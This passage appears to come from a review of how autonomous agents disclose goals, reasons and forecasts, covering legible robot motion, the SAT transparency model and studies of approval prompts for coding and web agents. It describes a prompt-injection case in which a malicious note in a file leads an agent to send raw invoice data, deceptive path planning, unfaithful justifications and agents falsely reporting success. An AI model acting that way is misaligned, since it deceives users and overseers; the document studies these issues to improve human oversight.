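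An estimate made before take-off also becomes outdated when the wind picks up. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes a quick statistical test that compares the agent's observations with its model's predictions and triggers a new assessment when one seems necessary. Suppose the rescue robot's model predicts that it will travel two kilometres in five minutes, but it covers only one. The robot would rerun its simulations with what it has learned and might tell the operator that it can no longer finish the search.

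When the robot in *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) has no useful model of a new place, it asks a person whether it is competent there. It starts in a corridor, where a person confirms that it detects people well, and it applies that answer to similar corridors without asking again. When it enters a lab room, it asks again, and the person answers that it is not competent there because it cannot detect the people in the room. This approach is sensible, but it requires someone who can see what the robot is missing, so an operator 50 kilometres from the mountain could not answer the question.

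After the task, the agent or its operator can compare the results with the forecast. One failed flight after a report of "good confidence" proves little, but if half the flights given that label fail, the label is wrong.

### Showing a goal by moving

A robot that works near people can also reveal its goal by the way it moves. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

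The word "legible" comes from handwriting. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) point out in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* that people write their diaries in their usual hand, with little effort, but take more trouble when somebody else has to read the result. A robot arm that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring cups moves as expected, but a person across the table can't tell for some time which cup it will take. She can tell sooner if the arm first swings out to one side.

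Their model assumes that the observer expects efficient movement. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and the observer regards costlier paths as exponentially less likely. She then reasons backwards from the path to the goal, using Bayes' rule. Strictly, she would have to consider every way in which the robot might continue. A workable shortcut considers only the cheapest way to reach each goal G:

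P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[cost so far + least remaining cost to G]) ÷ exp(−least cost from the start to G)

P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved, and ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The formula measures how much of a detour the robot has made if it is heading for G, and a bigger detour makes G less likely.

Suppose the rescue robot is flying to clearing A, and a ground crew wants to know whether to set out for A or for B. Both seem equally likely at first, and the minimum cost of reaching either is 10. The table compares two ways of flying to A, each at about the halfway point.

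| | Direct path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 5 | 5.5 |
| Least remaining cost to A | 5 | 5 |
| Least remaining cost to B | 6 | 7.5 |
| Detour if the goal is A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Detour if the goal is B | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of A | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Total cost of reaching A | 10 | 10.5 |

On the direct path, the two goals have weights of exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1) = 0.37, so the probability of A is 1 ÷ 1.37, or about 0.73. On the exaggerated path, the weights are exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and exp(−3) = 0.05, so the probability rises to about 0.92. By flying 5% further, the robot lets the crew set out with much more confidence.

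To compare whole paths, designers need one number for each. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual score, which averages the probability of the true goal, g\*, over the duration of the movement, T:

Legibility = ∫ P(g\* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt, from t = 0 to T

The weight f(t) is larger near the start because a clue is more useful while the observer can still act on it. By the time the robot is landing at A, its destination is already obvious.

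Maximising this score without limit produces strange behaviour. For example, the robot might make a huge loop, bringing its cost so far to 12, with a remaining cost of 8 to A or 14 to B. The formula gives A a probability of 0.998, although the whole trip will cost 20, twice what it should. The cost so far cancels out because it is the same for either goal. Unlike a real observer, the imaginary one never considers that the robot might be heading somewhere else or might have broken down.

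Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how far the robot's path may depart from the expected one. In their studies with novice users, exaggerating the path within such a limit made the goal significantly easier to infer, but exaggerating it further confused users and made them less sure what the robot was doing.

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested legible movement in a physical task that people and a robot did together. Her results suggest that predictable and legible movement improved performance, made the collaboration more fluent, and increased trust and comfort. The gains in performance matter more here than the gains in trust, since people in such a task don't need to trust the robot more than it deserves.

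Movement can also show what an agent has understood. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that have no goal of their own and must infer what a user wants in order to help her steer. The robot's movements show which goal it has inferred, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is. If a robot arm drifts towards the cup when the user wanted the spoon, she can correct it before it gets there.

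### When the agent's own account is wrong

The task model works well if the agent has the right goal and can detect its own mistakes. An agent built from explicit plans can display the goal written in its program, but a system that learned its behaviour from data may have no explicit goal to display. Even an accurate display shows only the program's goal, which may differ from what the user meant. For example, an operator who reads "searching valley" may not discover until evening that the robot skipped the gullies to minimise flying time.

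In Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, the alignment factor covers this problem, and the model quality factor covers the related problem of an inaccurate map. However, Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed methods only for outcome assessment and solver quality, and they describe the other factors as posing fundamental difficulties. In the earlier work that Israelsen and Ahmed summarise, the two finished factors assume that the agent has understood the user perfectly and that its model describes the task perfectly. If the map predates a landslide, all 10,000 simulated flights may pass safely through a gap that no longer exists. Running another 10,000 would make the score more precise but would not correct the error.

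Detecting mistakes also depends on the model. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes an approach called goal-driven autonomy, in which an agent compares the state it expected with the state it observes and looks for a cause when they differ. The cause may be a flawed model, a faulty perception or some hidden factor. This works when wind pushes a robot off course, because the robot's position doesn't match the plan.

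The robot cannot report an error when its sensors miss a victim. It registers nothing, just as it would over empty ground, so there is no mismatch to investigate. In the earlier mountain example, the robot misses 40% of victims, and none of those misses would appear in its error log. The context-specific detection rate is more useful here, because the operator can use it to estimate how many people the robot is likely to miss, though not where they are.

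An agent can report success falsely even when its program has been formally verified. Archibald and colleagues checked every state of their example drone's program and showed that a completed plan always leads to the label "success" and a blocked one to "failure". But the program counts the destination as reached when the drone's recorded position matches it. If the positioning system is wrong by a kilometre, the drone can report success while it is a kilometre away. Agents that learn can also report success falsely for reasons unrelated to their sensors.

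MCAS would have had the same problem on the Lion Air flight. A cockpit display of its current goal might have read "preventing a stall". That was what the program was trying to do, although no stall was coming. The message could still have helped, because it would have identified the function that was pushing the nose down when the crew needed to know. A display can report an agent's goal correctly even when the agent is wrong about the situation, and that may be enough for a user who can see the situation for herself.

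Legible movement has these problems too. It communicates the planner's goal even when that goal is wrong. Dragan shows that the same mathematics extends to deception. A designer can use it to calculate a path to one goal that makes another look likely.

The operator therefore needs some information from outside the robot's own sensors and model. A second aircraft with a different kind of sensor might find a victim the first missed, and an outside tester who hides dummies on a mountainside can count how many the robot finds.

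## The view that users must get reasons and forecasts

Suppose a rescue robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors to locate an emergency. Its operator hears that somebody has tampered with the ground sensors. If she knows how the robot picks its destination, she can steer it by hand until engineers have checked the sensors. But if she knows only its goal and its past success rate, she may not realize that the tampering affects the robot. The success rate doesn't reflect the tampering because it dates from when the sensors were working.

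Lyons uses an example like this to argue for his analytical model, which covers the principles a robot uses to make decisions. He expects this knowledge to be very useful when the right course of action is uncertain. Other researchers want users to have the agent's forecasts as well. Users can check the agent's reasons against facts it lacks, and can use its forecasts to object before the outcome occurs.

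The analytical model describes how a robot decides in general, but an explanation can also cover a single decision, such as today's flight to the eastern valley. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, call general explanations global and explanations of one outcome local. The operator learns from a global explanation that the tampering could matter. A local explanation might show that the robot chose today's destination from the satellite images alone, in which case she can let it carry on.

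### Explaining by goals and by data

A delivery robot at a junction might display the message "I turned left because I believe the road ahead is blocked". The message explains the robot's action by a goal (getting past) and a belief, much as people explain one another's actions. According to *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021), people explain machines' actions this way even when the machines don't explain themselves. Someone who sees a robot enter a burning house may well suppose that it wants to save a victim.

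Verhagen and colleagues contrast such goal-driven explanations with data-driven ones, which explain how a machine-learning program gets from its input to its output. At the junction, a data-driven explanation might show that the program classified the road as blocked mainly because of a dark patch in the camera image.

The goal-driven explanation lets a user who can see the road check the belief. If the road is clear, she can send the robot straight on. The check takes a second and requires no knowledge of image processing. The data-driven explanation lets her find out why the belief was wrong and when the mistake is likely to recur. If the dark patch was the shadow of a tree, she should expect trouble at other junctions on sunny afternoons, and an engineer can train the program on more pictures of shadows.

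Data-driven explanations tend to suit engineers better than users in a hurry. Rosenfeld and Richardson similarly think that the earliest explanations by computer programs, which were raw traces of the program's reasoning, are more appropriate for finding bugs than for other uses.

On the Lion Air flight, a message such as "pushing the nose down because one sensor shows it too high" would probably have helped the crew more than a message giving only MCAS's goal, because it would also have pointed to the faulty sensor. The crew could then have compared that sensor's reading with their other instruments, if they had time.

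Either kind of explanation can still answer the wrong question. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory that an explanation always answers a question about why one thing happened rather than another. "The road ahead is blocked" explains why the robot didn't go straight, but not why it turned left when turning right would have been shorter. A designer has to guess which alternative the user has in mind, or let the user ask.

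### Explanations and blame

Explanations also affect whom people hold responsible. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) studied how blame depends on a robot's autonomy and its transparency, meaning that the user understands why the robot did something unexpected. According to Lyons, when the robot had more autonomy, transparency had a greater effect, and people blamed the robot more and others less. Lyons concludes that transparency will become more important as machines become more autonomous.

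This is a lot to conclude from one study of blame. A user who blames the robot hasn't necessarily found the cause, and she may go on relying on it as before. Suppose a hospital robot takes medicine to the wrong ward because a nurse typed ward 6 by mistake. A good explanation would show that the order named ward 6, which would move blame away from the robot.

People may also blame an autonomous robot even when it gives no explanation. NC State describes a later experiment in which participants usually blamed the robot when told that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. One of the researchers said this could make it harder for employers to hold staff accountable for errors. An explanation can reduce this problem if it identifies who entered an instruction or changed a setting and describes what the robot did in response.

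### The SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, put goals, reasons and forecasts into one scheme, the SAT model. It has three levels:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints that the agent took into account, such as fuel or impassable ground.
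- Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

The three levels correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending and projecting), but they describe what a display should offer rather than what a person knows.

Chen and colleagues also drew on the belief, desire and intention (BDI) framework for designing agents. In a 2017 review for Australia's defence department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara describes an agent's intentions as the desires it has committed to achieving. An operator who can see an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions can tell whether it has a fact wrong, has the wrong goal, or has committed to a sensible goal at the wrong time.

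The SAT model's third source is Lee and See's purpose, process and performance. Chen and colleagues include all three at level 1, but they use "purpose" differently. For Lee and See it means what the designers built the agent to do, while in the SAT model it means the agent's current goal, such as detecting threats along a route. The SAT model therefore has no clear place for the designers' purpose, which Lyons thinks users should know first.

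In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues do not require an agent's display to show all three. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

They also want level 2 to include what the agent doesn't know. In one of their examples, a robot accompanies a squad of foot soldiers, and icons on its map mark needs, hazards and advantages. A blue icon with a phone mast means the robot needs to know more about signal strength in that area. A hazard icon might mean that rough ground could make it overheat, and a green eye means nothing blocks its view. A soldier who knows that the signal is good behind the next hill can tell the robot.

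### One decision at three levels

In several experiments that Bhaskara reviews, people chose between two plans for uncrewed vehicles, one of which the agent recommended. The example below has the same form, but the details are invented.

An unknown motorboat has stopped in a shipping lane 12 kilometres from a harbour, and a tanker will reach it in 40 minutes. An operator wants to know before then whether anyone is on board. She can send either an uncrewed boat or a drone, but the other must stay to guard the harbour. At level 1, her screen shows:

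> The goal is to find out within 40 minutes whether anyone is on the stopped motorboat. I recommend sending the uncrewed boat through the north channel. Both vehicles are ready.

The operator can check that the agent has the right task and the right deadline. But she knows that the drone flies at 72 kilometres an hour and the uncrewed boat does only 30, so the recommendation looks like a mistake. She might well overrule it. Level 2 adds:

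> The drone is faster, but its camera cannot see through fog, and the weather report shows thick fog at the site. The uncrewed boat can pull up alongside, where its camera still works.

Now the recommendation makes sense. A display could also show this reason without words. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell to draw vehicles that will arrive sooner as larger icons, and to use opacity to show how well each vehicle suits the task. The drone would appear as a large but faint icon, so the operator could see at a glance why the agent had passed over the faster vehicle. Level 3 adds:

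> The uncrewed boat would arrive in 24 minutes, with an 80% chance of an answer in time, whether or not there is fog. The drone would arrive in 10 minutes, with a 30% chance. These figures assume that the fog in the weather report, which is three hours old, is still there. If it has lifted, the drone's chance is 95%.

The operator can now work out how much the age of the weather report matters. If p is the probability that the fog is still there, the drone's chance of success is

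0.30p + 0.95(1 − p) = 0.95 − 0.65p

This is higher than 80% only if p is below 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.23, so she should send the drone only if she is at least 77% sure the fog has lifted. An old report is not enough reason to overrule the agent, but a call from a ship near the site might be.

The example also shows what an operator in a hurry would lose by skipping level 2. If the screen gave only the recommendation and the figures of 80% and 30%, she would send the uncrewed boat, as she would on a clear morning. She would save the time it takes to read the reason, but she would not know that it was worth calling about the fog.

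The statement of what the agent assumes resembles one in an experiment by Stowers and colleagues, as Bhaskara describes it. Participants read on a display that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent assumed the man would be found quickly. Including the assumption is more useful than saying only that the length is uncertain, because the user may know whether the assumption is true.

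The wording of a forecast can also affect the choice a person makes. In their review of research on how people understand probability, Chen and colleagues note that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but the same rise expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks large. People also tend to take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that military displays show the chance of success rather than the chance of failure. This may steady an operator's decisions, but it still influences them. An "80% chance of an answer" and a "20% chance of no answer" are the same forecast, and a designer has to choose one or show both.

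### Two-way communication

In the 2014 version of the SAT model, information goes mainly from the agent to the user. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a later version that adds communication from the user to the agent. For example, an agent might show that its plan takes account of constraints x, y and z. An operator with an intelligence report that the agent hasn't seen could then tell it to ignore z.

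In the harbour example, the operator might hear from a passing ship that the fog has lifted. If the agent has given its reasons, she can mark the fog as gone instead of only accepting or rejecting the recommendation. The agent will then recalculate and recommend the drone. It can also use the correction in its next decision, which it could not do if she had only overruled it.

The later version also treats the levels as a loop, because a change at one level affects the others. In its example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. The vehicle chooses the tree first and forecasts that it will get there, but the forecast changes when it meets an obstruction. It then uses what it has learned to plan a route around the obstruction to the sign, but it gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its position no longer matches its forecast, so it adopts the new goal of getting out of the mud, which a user who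 saw only the first plan would not know about.

The vehicle and the user also have to keep track of who is doing what. In the later version, the agent displays its model of the user's tasks and their shared tasks. If the display wrongly shows that she is watching the road behind, she can correct it before something approaches from that direction.

Two-way communication might reduce misuse too. The same work cites a study of flight planning in which the program made a poor recommendation. Of the participants who saw it before exploring the options themselves, 36% chose it. An agent that asked for the user's view first might prevent some of these errors. However, the two-way version of SAT is a proposal, and the experiments that led to it mostly tested one-way displays.

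It also gives users a new way to make mistakes. The operator might see a clear sky over the harbour and mark the fog as gone when it is still thick 12 kilometres away. The agent would then give the drone a 95% chance when the true figure was 30%. The screen should at least show that the operator entered the information about the fog, so that a colleague who takes over can question it.

### How SAT compares with Lyons's models

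The SAT model and Lyons's models overlap, but each covers things the other doesn't. Lyons also wants a robot to show what it understands about the people it works with. His teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task, and his human state model covers whether the user is tired, overloaded or upset.

| Lyons's model | What the user learns | Nearest match in SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Why the robot exists and how it treats people | No clear match |
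| Task | Current goal, progress, capabilities and errors | Mostly level 1, with limitations at levels 2 and 3 |
| Analytical | How the robot reaches decisions | Level 2 |
| Environment | Terrain, weather, hostility and time limits | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Teamwork | Who does which task | The later, two-way version |
| Human state | What the robot has noticed about the user's condition | Partly in the two-way version |
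| No separate model | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | Level 3 |

The analytical model and level 2 also differ in scope. Lyons mainly describes how the robot decides in general, while Chen and colleagues' examples of level 2 mostly explain the plan on the screen. The harbour operator needs some of both, because 40 minutes with a display isn't enough to learn from scratch how the agent works.

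### A different set of levels

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) also uses Endsley's three levels but puts different information into them. The levels are part of a "design space", which sets out three choices for a designer: what the agent communicates; whether this concerns an immediate action, a short-term plan or a broad goal; and whether the user sees, hears or feels it.

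Li and colleagues give three examples. A delivery drone beeps as it descends into a garden. A robot that helps with drilling vibrates a device on the worker's body when it is ready for the next step. A self-driving car projects two possible routes onto the road, with the time and cost of each, before the driver chooses. They argue that describing messages in this way helps designers notice neglected combinations, such as using touch to communicate a broad goal.

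The table shows how their levels of information differ from SAT's.

| Information | SAT (2014) | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Goals | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Planned actions | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| Reasoning and constraints | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Predicted outcomes | Level 3 | Level 3 |

Both arrangements are reasonable, because a goal can describe what an agent is doing or explain why. For example, "checking a victim for signs of life" answers an operator who asks what a rescue robot is doing, and also one who asks why it is hovering. Similarly, a planned action is both part of the agent's current plan and something it will do later.

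The difference becomes a problem when researchers report the effect of "adding level 2". Suppose operators make 70 correct decisions in 100 when they see only an agent's state, 80 when they also see its goal, and 82 when they see its reasons too. An experiment that follows SAT already shows the goal at level 1, so adding level 2 raises the number of correct decisions by 2, from 80 to 82. An experiment that follows the 2025 levels adds the goal and the reasons together, so the number rises by 12, from 70 to 82. The reasons contributed 2 in both cases, but somebody who compared the two papers might conclude that reasons are useful for one group of operators and not for the other.

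Experiments are hard to compare even without the 2025 scheme. Bhaskara found that researchers had put different things into the third step of their displays. Some added predicted outcomes, one added uncertainty, and others added the time the agent had received its information. Each step usually kept everything from the earlier steps, so later steps also gave people more to read. If people do worse at the third step, the cause may be the new kind of information or the amount of it all together.

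Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. Verhagen and colleagues found that researchers had used transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability, each at least once, to mean how well people can understand a system. They would limit "transparency" to disclosing information, such as a robot telling its teammate that they should search the kitchen. Adding that its sensors show two trapped people there would be "explainability". Chen and colleagues treat both messages as part of transparency. Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by publishing the exact text of each display and testing each item separately.

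### When a reason is true but useless

The case for giving reasons depends on what users can do with them. Suppose the harbour agent explained its choice of the north channel by listing the numerical weights in its route-planning formula. The list might be accurate, but the operator could not check it against anything she knew. If the agent instead said that the south channel was too shallow at low tide, she could check the tide table.

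A relevant reason can also leave too much work to the user. In experiments with an agent that suggested new routes for a convoy, one display gave the reason for a change, such as dense fog, and another added the age of the report, which matters because the fog may have lifted since. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that in the first experiment, adding the age undid the benefit of giving the reason, and suggests that participants found the time hard to interpret. The harbour display might do better because it shows what would change if the fog had lifted, but nobody has tested it.

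### When a reason is persuasive but wrong

An explanation can also sound convincing without describing how the agent reached its decision. Rosenfeld and Richardson call an explanation faithful to the extent that its logic matches the program's. They distinguish this from a justification, which argues that a decision is correct and need not be connected to how the program made it.

Suppose the harbour agent really picks vehicles by rota, and it is the uncrewed boat's turn. A separate program then writes an argument for the choice and mentions the fog. Everything on the screen about the fog may be true, even though the fog did not affect the choice. The operator could discover this if she marked the fog as gone and the recommendation stayed the same. This test is useful for any explanation, but she can run it only if the agent lets her change the facts.

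A justification can be useful even if it doesn't explain how the agent reached its answer. If the fog is too thick for the drone's camera, the uncrewed boat is the right choice, whatever made the agent recommend it. Rosenfeld and Richardson give the example of a neural network that scores how similar two pictures are. Most people can't understand how it arrives at the score, but they can check it by looking at the pictures themselves.

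She needs a faithful explanation when she wants to predict what the agent will do next. If she believes that it considered the fog, she will expect it to send the drone on a clear day, but the uncrewed boat may be next on the rota again. She will also trust the agent to notice fog in future, which it can't do. This mistake may be worse than having no explanation, because without one she would know that she didn't understand the agent.

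Rosenfeld and Richardson call a program transparent only if its explanation is both faithful and easy to understand. A small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions, can meet this standard. A deep neural network generally needs a separate tool to explain it, and the explanation may be easy to understand but not faithful, or faithful but hard to understand. Systems that learn can also give unfaithful accounts of their own behaviour.

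Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, and they think that a user who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. This is a better aim for designers than the one Rosenfeld and Richardson give, which is that the information an agent provides should build trust so that people accept its decisions. A designer who followed that advice literally would prefer whichever explanation persuaded the most users, including those who were right to object.

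### What a forecast leaves out

Forecasts depend on the agent's model of the world. The harbour agent's figure of 80% accounts for the distance, the uncrewed boat's speed and the tanker's arrival. But suppose fishing nets trailing from stopped boats in that area disable the uncrewed boat on one trip in four. If the designers left nets out of the model, the true chance of success is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%.

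The drone is now the better choice if 0.95 − 0.65p is above 0.60, which means p is below about 0.54. The operator should therefore send the drone even if there is a 50% chance that the fog is still there. With the agent's figures, she would have waited until she was 77% sure that it had lifted.

Showing uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, for the same reason that running more simulated flights doesn't correct an outdated map. The agent can warn that a weather report is three hours old if it records when reports arrive, but it cannot warn about nets if it has no information about them.

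The operator may know what the model leaves out, especially if she has worked in those waters for years. A bare figure of 80% gives her no reason to think of nets, because she might assume the agent has allowed for them. A short list of the factors in the forecast would let her notice that nets are missing. But she would have to read the list while the tanker was approaching, and on most days it would not change her decision.

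## The view that agents should disclose selectively

Lyons, like Chen and colleagues, accepts that reading a display takes time and attention, and wants designers to choose carefully what it shows. Others would go further and show most of the information only if it is likely to change what the user does.

### The case for saying less

Reading what an agent discloses takes attention away from watching what it does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that used websites for them, on a split screen that showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Participants avoided manipulative features of the websites, sometimes without recognising them. But the split screen raised their mental load and narrowed their attention, which made them less aware of the manipulation.

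Messages also lose their effect through repetition, even when they are all true. Coding agents, which write and run software, often ask permission before they change a file or execute a command. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time, and 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be worse.

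Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But somebody who has approved the last fifty prompts has little reason to expect a problem with the next one.

Some users turn off the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents with agents that handle files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that script contains.

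More information can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, the agent displayed its plan, every action, and summaries of groups of actions. Participants found this wordy and still missed errors. One participant, who had asked for extra items with a pizza, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

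For the third study, the researchers built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the display, participants found errors faster (Hedges' g = −0.65, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). These figures are rough because the study had 12 participants, but a designer who looked only at speed and confidence would have considered the display a clear improvement.

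### Fallon and Blaha's rule

If too much information is a problem, designers need a way to decide how much to show. For systems that learn, Fallon and Blaha (2018), in *Improving Automation Transparency*, propose choosing a point on a scale that runs from no disclosure to a prominent display of the agent's performance and reasoning. Information in a menu counts as less disclosure than the same information on the main screen. The right point depends on the user's workload and experience, the agent's reliability, and the consequences of an error.

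When errors do little harm, an agent can disclose less as it becomes more reliable and the user gets to know it. Fallon and Blaha compare this to an experienced human team, whose members coordinate with few words. A reliable agent should still disclose a lot to a new user, because she hasn't yet seen how well it works. It should also disclose a lot wherever errors are severe, even if the user is an expert and the agent rarely fails.

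A music recommender is the easy case for selective disclosure. Suppose it gives a reason for each song, such as "because you often play piano trios", and the listener takes three seconds to read it. For one song in 50, reading the reason lets her avoid a song she would otherwise have skipped after 20 seconds. Over 50 songs, she spends 150 seconds reading to save 20. (All the figures in these examples are invented.) The reasons may still be worth reading in her first week, because she learns from them what the program responds to, but after a year she can do without them.

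Suppose a clinician starts work at a hospital that uses a program to recommend drug doses. The program has performed well, but she hasn't seen its record. If the screen shows only a dose, she may reject good advice because it differs from what she learned elsewhere, or accept every recommendation because her colleagues do. She needs to know how often the program is right, which patients it does badly for, and what information it used to recommend this dose.

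Two years later, she knows the program well. Suppose its reasons take her ten seconds to read and reveal a wrong dose once in 500 prescriptions. She then spends about 83 minutes reading for each wrong dose she catches. If that dose would have destroyed a patient's kidneys, the time is well spent, so under the rule the program should keep showing her its reasons.

However, the calculation assumes that she reads the 499th explanation as carefully as the first. If she now reads only one in ten, chosen roughly at random, she will miss nine in ten of the wrong doses. The rule sets only how much the agent shows, and when errors are severe, the agent shows a lot even to the expert who is most likely to have stopped reading.

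A better display would change the type of information she sees as well as the amount. She no longer needs the program's general error rate, but she does need to know that this patient's last kidney test is nine days old, because she can't have learned that from experience. Fallon and Blaha distinguish the type of information from the amount, but their rule covers only the amount, and they propose it without testing it in an experiment.

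### Details on demand and adaptive displays

Designers can also let users decide part of what the agent discloses. Fallon and Blaha borrow a principle from Ben Shneiderman's work on displays of data, "overview first, zoom and filter, details on demand". The dosing program might show the dose and one line about the old kidney test. A tap would bring up the patient's weight, test results and other medicines, and a second tap would bring up the program's record with similar patients. This would let the new clinician see everything without making the expert read more than she needs.

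Selective disclosure suits facts that matter a great deal to a few people. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) discusses model cards, documents in which developers describe a model's training, intended uses and test results. The card for OpenAI's GPT-4 runs to more than 60 pages. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system may want all that detail, but casual users won't read it, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that short notes within the product may serve them better.

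An adaptive display automatically adjusts how much information it shows. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that drafts emails. If it asks about tone, length and recipients every time, it wastes the user's time on questions she has already answered. A better agent would use her earlier answers and ask only when a request is new or ambiguous.

It is difficult for the agent to work out when the user needs less information. A display might shorten its messages after a hundred approvals in a row, on the assumption that she knows the agent well. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline, in which case the display would remove information she had never absorbed. Fallon and Blaha also allow for a display that the user adjusts herself, which avoids this mistake but gives her one more thing to manage.

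### Better figures or a better division of work

Agents can also save users' attention by replacing explanations with other aids, such as confidence figures. In *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) review research on human-machine teams. They place users on a spectrum from "opposition" (extreme distrust) to "loafing" (extreme complacency), with "algorithmic vigilance" as the ideal in the middle. They accept that transparency may be crucial for reaching that ideal, but they don't equate it with explanation. Users may benefit more, they suggest, from figures for confidence and performance, or from dynamic task allocation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change.

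Explanations are less useful for loafing users, because they help only if users think about them. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues describe people who follow a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to engage with either the recommendations or the explanations. Dividing the work differently can help even if users don't read explanations. The dosing program could handle routine prescriptions and pass every patient with failing kidneys to the clinician without suggesting a dose. She would have to think about those patients because she would have no advice to agree with.

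Selective disclosure only works if the program identifies the hard cases. If it classifies a patient with failing kidneys as routine, the clinician never sees the case. A program that explained every dose would at least give her a chance to notice the error.

The argument for figures is also open to doubt. In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but information about the automation's confidence did not. Zerilli and colleagues expect that reducing distrust will matter more in the longer term than reducing complacency. Surveys and incident reports on coding agents, though, suggest that complacency is the more pressing problem with those agents, at least for now.

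### Approval requests in experiments

An experiment on approval requests gives the selective view only partial support. Suppose a user tells an agent to send her auditor "summary totals only" from a set of invoices. A malicious note in one of the files leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can tell that something is wrong only if she knows what went into the file.

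Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers requests of this kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The first, a bare prompt, described the action briefly. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and gave their combined effect in one statement, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It did not include a judgment on whether this broke the user's instructions.

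The table gives the results. The d′ column shows sensitivity, calculated from all the decisions made with each display. An approved safe request counts as a hit, and an approved unsafe one counts as a false alarm.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | d′ | Median time per decision | Workload score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
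| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Linked facts | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the bare prompt, although each decision took more than twice as long. Organising the same facts better seems to have reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but this is less certain. The 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory.

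The conditions also favoured full disclosure. A session lasted about 20 minutes, and every second request was unsafe, so participants had good reason to read the log. A developer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand, at the end of a long day, may get much less out of it.

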